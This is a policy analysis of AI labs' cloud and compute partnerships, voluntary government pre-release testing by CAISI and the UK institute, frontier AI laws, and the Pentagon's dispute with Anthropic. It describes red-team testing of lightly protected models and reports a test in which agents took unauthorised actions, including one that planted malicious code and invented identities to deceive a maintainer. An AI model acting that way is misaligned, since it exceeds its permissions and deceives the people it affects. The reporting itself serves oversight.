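On 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that Amazon would invest $50 billion in it. OpenAI would spend $100 billion with AWS over eight years, on top of the $38 billion it had already committed, and would use about two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips. Amazon's investment would cover about 36% of the combined $138 billion, close to the share for Anthropic's deals with Amazon and Google.

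Much of Amazon's money was conditional. According to GeekWire's review of the securities filings, Amazon was due to invest the first $15 billion by the end of March. It could buy the other $35 billion in shares at any time, and had to buy them if OpenAI filed for a stock-market listing or reached a milestone that the companies blacked out in the filing. That obligation expires at the end of 2028, or earlier if the two companies end their separate collaboration agreement. A commercial dispute could therefore cost OpenAI most of the investment.

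OpenAI's collaboration with Amazon had to fit around Microsoft's remaining rights. Only Azure could host OpenAI's "stateless" API, through which a program sends a request, gets an answer and closes the connection. OpenAI and Amazon planned a "stateful" service for AWS customers, which would keep context and remember earlier work. In a joint statement with Microsoft, OpenAI (2026) said Azure would still host any stateless requests from the Amazon partnership.

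Under this division, AWS became the only outside cloud company that could sell Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents, but Frontier would keep running on Azure. Amazon would therefore sell a service that ran on the machines of a rival, Microsoft, which would also receive a share of the revenue.

Foley (2026) reports in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that Microsoft suggested it might dispute the Amazon deal but took no legal action. Two months later, the companies resolved the conflict with an amendment, announced by OpenAI (2026) on 27 April, that lets the lab sell all its products through any cloud. Foley notes that OpenAI already had deals with AWS and Google, so the amendment partly approved what was already happening.

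In return, Microsoft no longer has to pay OpenAI a share of the revenue from OpenAI products it resells, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) explains. Neither company has published the sums involved, so outsiders cannot tell which gained more. Investors seem to have thought Microsoft lost out. Its shares fell about 3% that day, while those of Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, rose slightly, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*.

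The next day, Amazon announced plans to host OpenAI's models, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms* (2026). Google followed on 21 October, according to CNA's *OpenAI to sell its top models on Google Cloud*. Help Net Security's *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (2026) reports that Google began with a private preview for selected businesses. Their spending on OpenAI's models counts towards their existing spending commitments with Google. A company with money left in such a commitment can try the models without a new budget or a new supplier, which gives labs a good reason to offer their models on every large cloud.

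### How the AGI clause worked

From the start, Microsoft's licence covered only "pre-AGI" technology. OpenAI later explained, in a passage quoted by VentureBeat, that the six members of its nonprofit board would decide when it had reached AGI. Microsoft would have no licence or other commercial rights to such a system. It would presumably have kept its rights to the older models, but these would have lost much of their value once OpenAI had a far better one.

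OpenAI's stated mission was to make sure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and the clause let the board decide what to do with such a system without first buying back Microsoft's rights. Microsoft worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early, according to Fortune (2025). In Emerson's terms, the clause also gave OpenAI power over Microsoft in negotiations, even if the board never invoked it.

The strength of the threat depended on how AGI was defined. OpenAI's charter describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is open to interpretation. In 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on a financial test. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a press account of the documents, according to which OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits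 its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. OpenAI was losing money, so it would have struggled to claim it had passed this test.

The clause still caused friction between OpenAI and Microsoft. According to OODA Loop's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI executives believed they would soon be able to declare AGI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach that benchmark, and Microsoft was pushing to remove the clause.

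The October 2025 agreement made the AGI clause much less dangerous for Microsoft. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but independent experts would have to verify it, and Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032 whatever they decided. Confirmation by the experts would still have ended Microsoft's exclusivity and the revenue-sharing agreement. It could also have cut off Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods before 2030, when that access was otherwise due to end. A few experts would therefore have decided terms worth a great deal of money by ruling on a concept that researchers still dispute.

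The April 2026 amendment removed that risk. OpenAI's payments now continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Foley both read this wording as ending the clause.

Microsoft had a clear reason to want this, since it no longer risks losing income because of a declaration. OpenAI gave up the chance to stop paying early, but it had its own reasons. Data Center Dynamics, citing the Financial Times, reported that the clause could make it hard for OpenAI to raise the money it needed from Microsoft or other technology companies. Those companies might have had no right to use the technology they were paying to develop. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the lab would have chosen a different structure had it known how much capital it would need. By February 2026 he was telling CNBC, as quoted by GeekWire, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets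 reached."

### Two weaker ties

Microsoft and OpenAI had to negotiate for years to loosen their agreement. Other ties are much easier to leave. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in all. But either company could end the arrangement on 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). (Anthropic's October filing calls the supplier SpaceXAI.)

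SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, then described the deal as a 180-day lease that might or might not continue for years. Telegraph India's *Elon Musk says SpaceX signed six-month Colossus AI lease agreement with Anthropic* quotes him as saying SpaceX asked for the short term because it might need the machines back if compute became very scarce.

Both companies had practical reasons to accept such terms. Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026) reports that SpaceX had struggled to connect the data centre, Colossus 1, to its others because of communication delays and mismatched chips. Anthropic needed capacity sooner than Amazon and Google could reportedly supply it, according to The Tech Portal's *Elon Musk clarifies SpaceX’s Colossus AI lease with Anthropic* (2026). So SpaceX earned money from machines it could not use well, and Anthropic could raise its customers' usage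 limits at once.

Neither company had used the exit by late 2026, and the deal grew. Its maximum value was $84.5 billion in September, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), and had risen to $120.5 billion by Anthropic's October filing. The earliest exit dates also moved back, according to a comparison of the two companies' filings in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026). Either side could originally have left by early November 2026, but under the new terms neither can give notice until January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other, so the earliest possible exits are in April and May.

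The short notice period probably reflects how SpaceX likes to sell computing more than any distrust of Anthropic. Google also rents computing from SpaceX, for $920 million a month, and can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027 (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*).

Nvidia's plan to invest in OpenAI was even less binding, because the companies had signed only a letter of intent, which records what the parties hope to agree on. In September 2025 they announced that Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in stages, as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. They did not carry out the plan as announced. GeekWire reports that Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI's February 2026 funding round, alongside $30 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank and Amazon's larger commitment.

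Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI shrank, so the announced figure of $100 billion was a poor guide to how closely the two companies would tie themselves together. OpenAI still had access to Nvidia's chips, and its 2025 contract with AWS alone covered hundreds of thousands of them. The SpaceX contract, which either side could cancel, more than doubled in potential value within five months.

### Do ties between competitors last?

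Research on other industries gives some reason to expect partnerships between rivals to break down. *When Competition Eclipses Cooperation* (Park and Russo, 1996) followed 204 joint ventures in electronics and found that those between direct competitors were more likely to fail. A competitor can use what it learns from a partnership to win its partner's customers. OpenAI's ties with Microsoft and Google, and Anthropic's with SpaceX, carry this risk.

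Partners may stay together even when they compete if they have other partners in common. In *When the Social Structure Overshadows Competitive Incentives* (2011), Polidoro, Ahuja and Mitchell found that shared partners made joint ventures in the chemical industry less likely to break up, even where competition gave the owners a reason to leave. One explanation is that a company that mistreats one partner may damage its reputation with the others. Leading AI companies share many partners. Amazon and Microsoft have each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google supplies both labs with computing.

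Neither study applies directly to AI. A joint venture is a separate business that its owners can usually sell or close, while a lab with a large minimum commitment to a cloud provider has to keep paying even if relations worsen. The biggest ties may therefore have survived more because of their contracts than because of trust or shared partners. The SpaceX contract will be a better test from early 2027, when either side can give notice.

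Koka, Madhavan and Prescott (2006), in *The Evolution of Interfirm Networks*, distinguish four patterns of change in a company's ties:

- **Expansion:** the company adds new partners and drops few old ones.
- **Churning:** new partners replace old ones.
- **Strengthening:** the company does more with the partners it already has.
- **Shrinking:** the company drops ties without replacing them.

Expansion best describes OpenAI, which worked with Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon after the January 2025 change while keeping Microsoft. OpenAI also strengthened its tie to Microsoft somewhat, promising it an extra $250 billion in the same agreement that ended the right of first refusal. Anthropic's growing contract with SpaceX is another example of strengthening. Churning would require a lab to leave one large provider for another, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has done.

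Koka and colleagues expected companies to expand their networks when both uncertainty and available resources were growing. This only partly describes the AI industry. Investors had plenty of money for the labs, but compute was scarce, which led labs to look for more suppliers. These are also a few famous cases over a short period, so they are weak evidence of how long ties usually last across the wider network.

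### What loosened them

Competition is the usual explanation for OpenAI's move away from exclusivity, but there are at least three others: the shortage of compute, preparation for a stock-market listing and pressure from competition authorities. Each would affect different terms of the agreement, which makes it possible to tell them apart to some extent.

A shortage of compute should first loosen the terms on who can supply it, and it did. Under the right of first refusal that Microsoft accepted in January 2025, OpenAI could buy elsewhere only the compute that Microsoft did not want to supply. One would expect this if OpenAI needed more than Microsoft was willing to build. Demand for chips was still growing when OpenAI added Google as a supplier that summer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI expands cloud partnerships, taps Google for ChatGPT infrastructure in multiple countries*. The shortage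 also explains why Anthropic rented machines from a direct rival on terms that let the rival take them back. It does less to explain why Microsoft gave up the exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models. Selling through other clouds may give OpenAI access to more machines, but OpenAI could already rent machines from those clouds without changing who sold its models.

Preparation for a stock market listing better explains the changes to ownership and the AGI clause. Fortune (2025) reports that the October 2025 agreement lifted long-standing limits on OpenAI's ability to raise capital. Before the Amazon deal, OpenAI was reportedly trying to list by the last quarter of 2026, in a race with Anthropic (Sherwood News). Investors would want to know how much OpenAI owed Microsoft and for how long, and the April amendment set a cap and an end date. The companies cited "greater predictability" and did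 not mention a listing, so the motive is an inference from the timing and the terms. It is also hard to separate from competition, because OpenAI was trying to list before Anthropic did.

The evidence that antitrust pressure loosened these ties is weaker. Google reportedly asked the FTC to end Microsoft's exclusive hosting deal (Maxwell, 2024, *Leaked Documents Show OpenAI Has a Very Clear Definition of ‘AGI’*). The FTC published its study of the partnerships in January 2025, the same month that Microsoft gave up exclusivity on new capacity. Companies negotiate such changes over months, so the study's publication is unlikely to have caused this one, though the year-long inquiry behind it may have made Microsoft more willing to compromise. An analyst quoted by Foley thought the April 2026 amendment "should help distract regulators" worried about customers becoming locked in to Microsoft. The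 companies may have welcomed that effect, but there is no sign that any authority ordered the amendment, and both had commercial reasons to make it.

Competition is the most convincing explanation for the end of exclusive sales. In 2025 Anthropic got nearly half its revenue through Amazon's and Google's clouds, where OpenAI could not offer its leading models in the same way. An analyst told CIO Dive (2026) that OpenAI could not risk staying on one cloud while rivals sold through several. The timing fits this explanation, since Microsoft agreed to end exclusive sales two months after the Amazon deal, and Amazon announced its plans to host the models a day later. Microsoft also had less to lose by letting OpenAI sell elsewhere, because it had invested in Anthropic and become less reliant on OpenAI. Another of Foley's analysts said that Microsoft was reducing its exposure to OpenAI. But the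 analysts were outsiders, and the companies' internal documents might show a different order of motives.

Competition can also tighten ties. It ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, but it also led to a narrower one for Amazon. When Amazon invested $50 billion in OpenAI, it became the only outside cloud company with the right to sell Frontier. A cloud provider investing that much wants something its rivals cannot offer, as Microsoft did in 2019.

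## How do governments get to test models before release?

Voluntary agreements let governments test some of the most capable models before release, for as long as the labs are willing. As of December 2026, no law in the United States or the United Kingdom required labs to submit models for such testing. A lab that stops showing its new models to a government testing centre owes nothing, whereas a lab that walks away from a large cloud contract may still owe tens of billions of dollars.

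### What a testing agreement involves

The first US agreements date from August 2024, when the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, signed separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), set out the main terms in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute would get access to major new models before and after their release and research with the labs how to measure and reduce risks. It would also work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

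*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the memoranda are not legally binding. Their full texts do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot check how much time testers get, whether a lab can veto publication, or how much notice either side must give before withdrawing.

More is known about the testing itself, because both labs described it in September 2025. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic says it gave both institutes several versions of its models, from completely unprotected ones to ones with every safeguard switched on. Testers could develop an attack on the least protected version and then adapt it to the others. They also received prototypes of new safeguards, documents explaining how these worked, a record of known weaknesses, and the scores that Anthropic's detection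 software gave to each attempted attack.

OpenAI gave the UK institute similar access, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). British testers could read the reasoning of the models that monitor users for dangerous requests. For these testers, OpenAI also switched off individual protections and the system that bans suspicious accounts. The testers could therefore find weaknesses much faster than real attackers, who have none of these advantages.

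In return, the labs get reports of flaws that their own staff missed. In July 2025, CAISI found two in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. The testers first thought attackers could not exploit the flaws, then worked out a method that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed both within one business day. The UK institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports between May and August that year. The two teams met roughly once a week, and the testers tried again after each round of repairs. An attack found by government testers led Anthropic to redesign part of its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack.

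These accounts come from the companies themselves, which had good reason to choose examples that reflected well on them. OpenAI does report that the UK institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger after the work than before. Neither lab describes giving testers any power to delay a release.

Publishing the test results was once a normal part of the arrangement. The US and UK institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in December 2024, and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* publicly summarized the findings and linked to a longer technical report.

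### CAISI's changing role

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and criticised the use of national security as a pretext for regulation. According to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, the renamed center would do much the same work, which included evaluating models, arranging voluntary agreements and serving as the industry's main contact in government.

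Lutnick also wanted the centre to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments (Oduro, 2025, *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*). Oduro argues that the change favoured industry over the academics and civil society groups that the old institute was meant to work with. Defending companies from foreign regulation also fits awkwardly with testing their models, because the centre may be reluctant to embarrass companies it is meant to defend. But it still looked for serious faults after it was renamed, and found the ChatGPT Agent flaws a month later.

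In May 2026, CAISI announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated theirs to fit President Trump's AI Action Plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that developers often supplied models that had reduced or no safeguards, so that testers could measure their capabilities. Experts from other agencies could take part and gave feedback through a task force that CAISI convened. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings.

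CAISI also gets some of its tests from private companies. Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, worked with the centre on a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for both harmless and harmful purposes. Scale kept the questions private because models can learn the answers to widely circulated tests, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

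The public soon learned less about the centre's work. Within a week of the May announcement, the Commerce Department had removed details of the agreements from its website (Reuters, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, 2026). In June, the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing where possible, arguing that open findings help other researchers. Executive Order 14409 had just told other agencies to build classified tests of models' hacking abilities.

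CAISI still published some of its work. A letter to Lutnick from the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) cites an assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, that CAISI and the UK institute published in July. Khanna complained that the centre no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Anyone can download Kimi K3, so governments can test it without an agreement. They need the labs' cooperation to test closed models and any model that has not yet been released.

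### Who CAISI answers to

The centre had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. The Washington Post reported that officials were worried about his links to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official said that Fall's appointment had always been temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), but Khanna cites reports that the White House forced him out too. NIST's head, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director and still held both jobs in November.

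By then the centre had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The AP cites two former government officials who knew about the discussions and asked not to be named. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

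Critics told AP that the arrangement could politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that officials might change or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money, both of which it needs. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI played only a small part when the administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models in June. Its staff seem to have tested the technology days earlier, but the decision resulted from a struggle among senior officials, advisers and business leaders.

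Two anonymous sources are weak evidence, and they described a request about reporting, not a changed result. The removal of Burns and the halt in publishing are better documented and do more to undermine the centre's independence. Unless the centre publishes its evaluations, nobody outside government can compare its findings with what officials said about a model or tell whether the White House has influenced those findings.

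CAISI never had much formal protection from political pressure. It belongs to a department whose head the president can fire at will, and no statute fixed its duties. It also depends on the companies it tests for access to their unreleased models. Closer ties to the White House could make it more independent of the labs, if officials were willing to use their influence on its behalf. But those ties would also make it easier for officials to suppress a finding that hurt a favoured company or an American lead over China.

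### The UK institute

The UK's AI Security Institute also has no regulatory powers, but it has more money than CAISI. AP puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's. Transformer includes part of a government loan, which brings CAISI's budget to about $15 million for 2026, and reports that the UK institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Both comparisons imply a UK budget of $80–90 million.

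The UK's AI Security Institute says it works with labs to teach governments about the risks of AI and to help developers secure their systems. It appears to have more influence within its government than CAISI does. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre.

The UK institute's contribution is also more visible. Transformer notes that OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British testers and none found by CAISI. The difference may reflect the quality of the two bodies' work, or it may reflect American secrecy, because a lab cannot publicly credit a classified finding.

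The UK institute has little power over companies based in another country, however good its testers are. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Cabinet Office replied that Anthropic and the institute still worked closely together and that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release a week earlier.

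The institute could still examine the model later, but its findings could no longer change the safeguards before launch. Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5.1 to selected US organisations because of its abilities in cybersecurity and biology. Ticong (2026) points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that this does not fully explain the decision to keep the model from the institute before release, because the institute had been able to test Mythos 5 despite a similar restriction.

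The institute had recently published an unflattering report on tests in which agents had internet access and some safeguards were switched off. It recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and 17 of the actions involved Mythos 5. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. There is no direct evidence that Anthropic was retaliating, although the timing might suggest it. Anthropic acknowledged the episode, said that its own security failures had contributed, and paused some outside cybersecurity tests while it tightened its controls.

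Later that month, the institute also faced losing access to OpenAI's new models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either lab. This was Anthropic's second refusal within a month.

The break was temporary. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) describes a test of a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic launched in November.

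### What the law requires

The two main American state laws on frontier AI require labs to disclose information, not to submit to tests. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and regularly send it summaries of any risks they have assessed from using models inside the company.

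New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. It applies from January 2027.

| Arrangement | Who must act | What they must do | Can they refuse, and at what cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI and UK agreements | Nobody, in law | Labs offer models, information and technical help | Yes, with no legal penalty |
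| SB 53 (California) | Large frontier developers; some duties also cover smaller ones | Publish safety plans and model reports, report incidents | No; up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York), from 2027 | Large frontier developers | Publish safety plans, report incidents | No; up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Frontier developers | Take part in a federal evaluation system without binding safety standards | The government could block a dangerous model |
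| MONITOR Act (federal bill) | Developers of advanced models | Get approval before release | No lawful release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (federal draft) | Frontier developers | Accept government evaluators inside the company | The government could block a dangerous model |

The state fines are small for companies this large. At its October 2026 revenue rate, Anthropic took in $1 million about every six and a half minutes. Repeated violations would cost more, and a lawsuit by a state attorney general could damage a lab's reputation with customers and investors.

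SB 53 puts some indirect pressure on labs to accept outside testing. A large developer must disclose in its report on a new model how far outside evaluators were involved, so a lab that keeps them out cannot hide it. Labs must also follow their published safety plans, which makes a promise of government testing in a plan partly enforceable. The lab could still remove the promise, but it would have to publish and justify the change.

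The three federal proposals would go much further. None was law in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the mildest. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make testing, which is now voluntary, a condition of release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through actions nobody intended. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

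Congress has also considered strengthening CAISI without giving it power over the labs. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee worked on in June 2026, would give the centre a permanent basis in law and raise its funding to $20 million. A broader draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Trahan would have authorised $100 million and required frontier companies to hire licensed auditors, but would not have made them follow the auditors' advice. In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI supports a stronger CAISI and says the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems.

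The White House has preferred voluntary measures. In August it said it had finished a framework for evaluating advanced models, but it did not release the document or say when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). In September, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord with the president. It calls for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. None of these steps involves a government tester, and the accord is not enforceable in court (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*). Microsoft's chief executive attended the event but did not sign, although his company has a testing agreement with CAISI.

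### How much leverage does a tester have?

Voluntary testing can be fast. OpenAI and the UK institute ran several rounds of finding and fixing weaknesses in four months, while the company was launching two major products. Labs can also be candid with testers. They have handed over unprotected models and lists of their own weaknesses, while SB 53 mostly requires published summaries, from which companies may remove trade secrets. A law could force a lab to hand over a model, but could not easily make engineers explain it well or build special versions for testers. A company might also share less if it feared that a bad result would delay its product.

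The same companies can shut testers out, however. CAISI can get an unreleased Claude or GPT model only from its developer. The labs value the centre's security expertise and the credibility that government testing brings, but they can get some of both from private evaluators. AP notes that companies can also limit these evaluators' access or stop using them. Emerson's theory of power and dependence therefore implies that, on testing alone, the labs have more power over CAISI than it has over them.

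The US government as a whole has much more power over labs than its testing centre, CAISI. In June 2026 the government restricted Anthropic's most advanced models for nearly three weeks, then lifted the restrictions after Lutnick said the company had dealt with its concerns, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Anthropic already had a testing agreement, but that did not protect it. A lab might reasonably cooperate with CAISI to avoid restrictions, but it has less reason to do so if cooperative labs face the same restrictions as uncooperative ones.

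A tester that can lose its access may also soften its criticism. The UK institute evidently did not when it reported on Mythos 5, but a less secure organisation might. Outsiders cannot easily detect this kind of caution, especially when the tester does not publish its findings.

The evidence favours voluntary agreements as a way to find and fix flaws. They are a poor way to stop a dangerous release, because the lab decides whether and when testers see the model and what to do about their findings. A legal right of access would ensure that testers see the model, and labs could still offer more than the law required. It is uncertain whether labs would be as open with a tester that could block their products, since neither the US nor the UK has given a tester that power.

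Mandatory approval under the MONITOR Act would also make labs wait for the government before releasing a model, whereas testers now have to finish before a launch date the lab has chosen. If the work fell to a centre with a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent director, the wait could be long, and companies would press officials to approve models that nobody had properly tested.

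## What happens when a government is both customer and rule-maker?

Governments both test AI models and buy them. An ordinary customer that dislikes a lab's terms can only buy from someone else, but a government can also use its legal powers against the lab. In early 2026, the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used such powers against Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use Claude for two purposes.

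### How the contract broke down

In one of the resulting lawsuits, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

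Military users had looser terms than commercial customers. They could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which the software itself picks a target and launches the strike.

That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal decisions made by AI alone and on mass surveillance. It did not think Claude was reliable enough to make lethal decisions alone, and it argued that AI allowed surveillance on a scale that existing law did not anticipate. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every AI contract.

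An Anthropic executive added to the distrust by questioning Claude's use in an overseas military operation when speaking to a military software vendor. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic gave the court press reports identifying the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

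On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new term. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The second threat implied that the government needed Anthropic, which contradicted the first threat's premise that the company was too dangerous to use.

Amodei refused in public two days later. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred every company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He then signed formal designations under two laws.

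The contract itself gave the Pentagon little leverage, because $100 million a year was only about 2% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. Hegseth's order to contractors was far more dangerous to the company. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the military, and the order, read literally, would have made them choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic could have lost most of its compute and nearly half its sales.

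### The San Francisco ruling

Anthropic sued over both designations on 9 March. It needed two lawsuits, Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains, because Hegseth had used both a 2011 military procurement law and a broader 2018 supply chain law, and challenges under the 2018 law go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Lin heard the case about the designation under the 2011 law, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On 26 March she temporarily blocked all three in an order that took effect a week later, and on 27 August she ruled against the government.

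The 2011 law concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. Lin read this as covering secret acts such as planting malicious code. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and negotiated over them for months.

Lin also found that the Pentagon had misunderstood the technology. Its case rested on a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, the official negotiating the contract, warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. But a model installed on military systems does not change, and Anthropic cannot access it or shut it off. The government abandoned that claim and then argued that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it, and that it had offered no evidence that its tests would miss such tampering.

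The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Its own rules called for a risk assessment by its intelligence chief, and the law required it to tell Congress which milder measures it had considered. It did neither, and it gave Anthropic no chance to respond before acting.

Finally, Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. In his memo, Michael cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with a sincere fear of sabotage. Lin left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, but government lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

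### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The 2018 law's wider definition covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" how the product works. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided by two votes to one on 25 September, Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic met that definition.

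Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, whether or not the company means harm. Claude had already refused some requests from government users. In his view, the Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed, a phrase quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

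National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* summarises the rest of Katsas's reasoning. He found that the Pentagon could cut ties with Anthropic outright rather than slowly review each system that used Claude, and that the need to act quickly justified hearing Anthropic's objections afterwards. He also rejected the retaliation claim, because Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment and lost the Pentagon's business only when it refused a contract term.

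Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" ends a list of hostile acts and so should cover only acts of the same kind. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor that openly enforces a lawful restriction must give it up if the secretary objects, or risk being called a national security threat.

| | 2011 military procurement law | 2018 supply chain law |
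|---|---|---|
| Who might pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest wording | "Otherwise subvert" a system | "Otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Who decided | Lin, in San Francisco | Three judges of the D.C. Circuit |
| Outcome | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |
| What the Pentagon may do | Choose other suppliers in the ordinary way | Keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it |

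Both rulings can stand because they apply different laws and neither court reviews the other's decisions. Katsas accepted that Lin could reasonably find no bad motive, since the law she applied required a bad motive and the law he applied did not.

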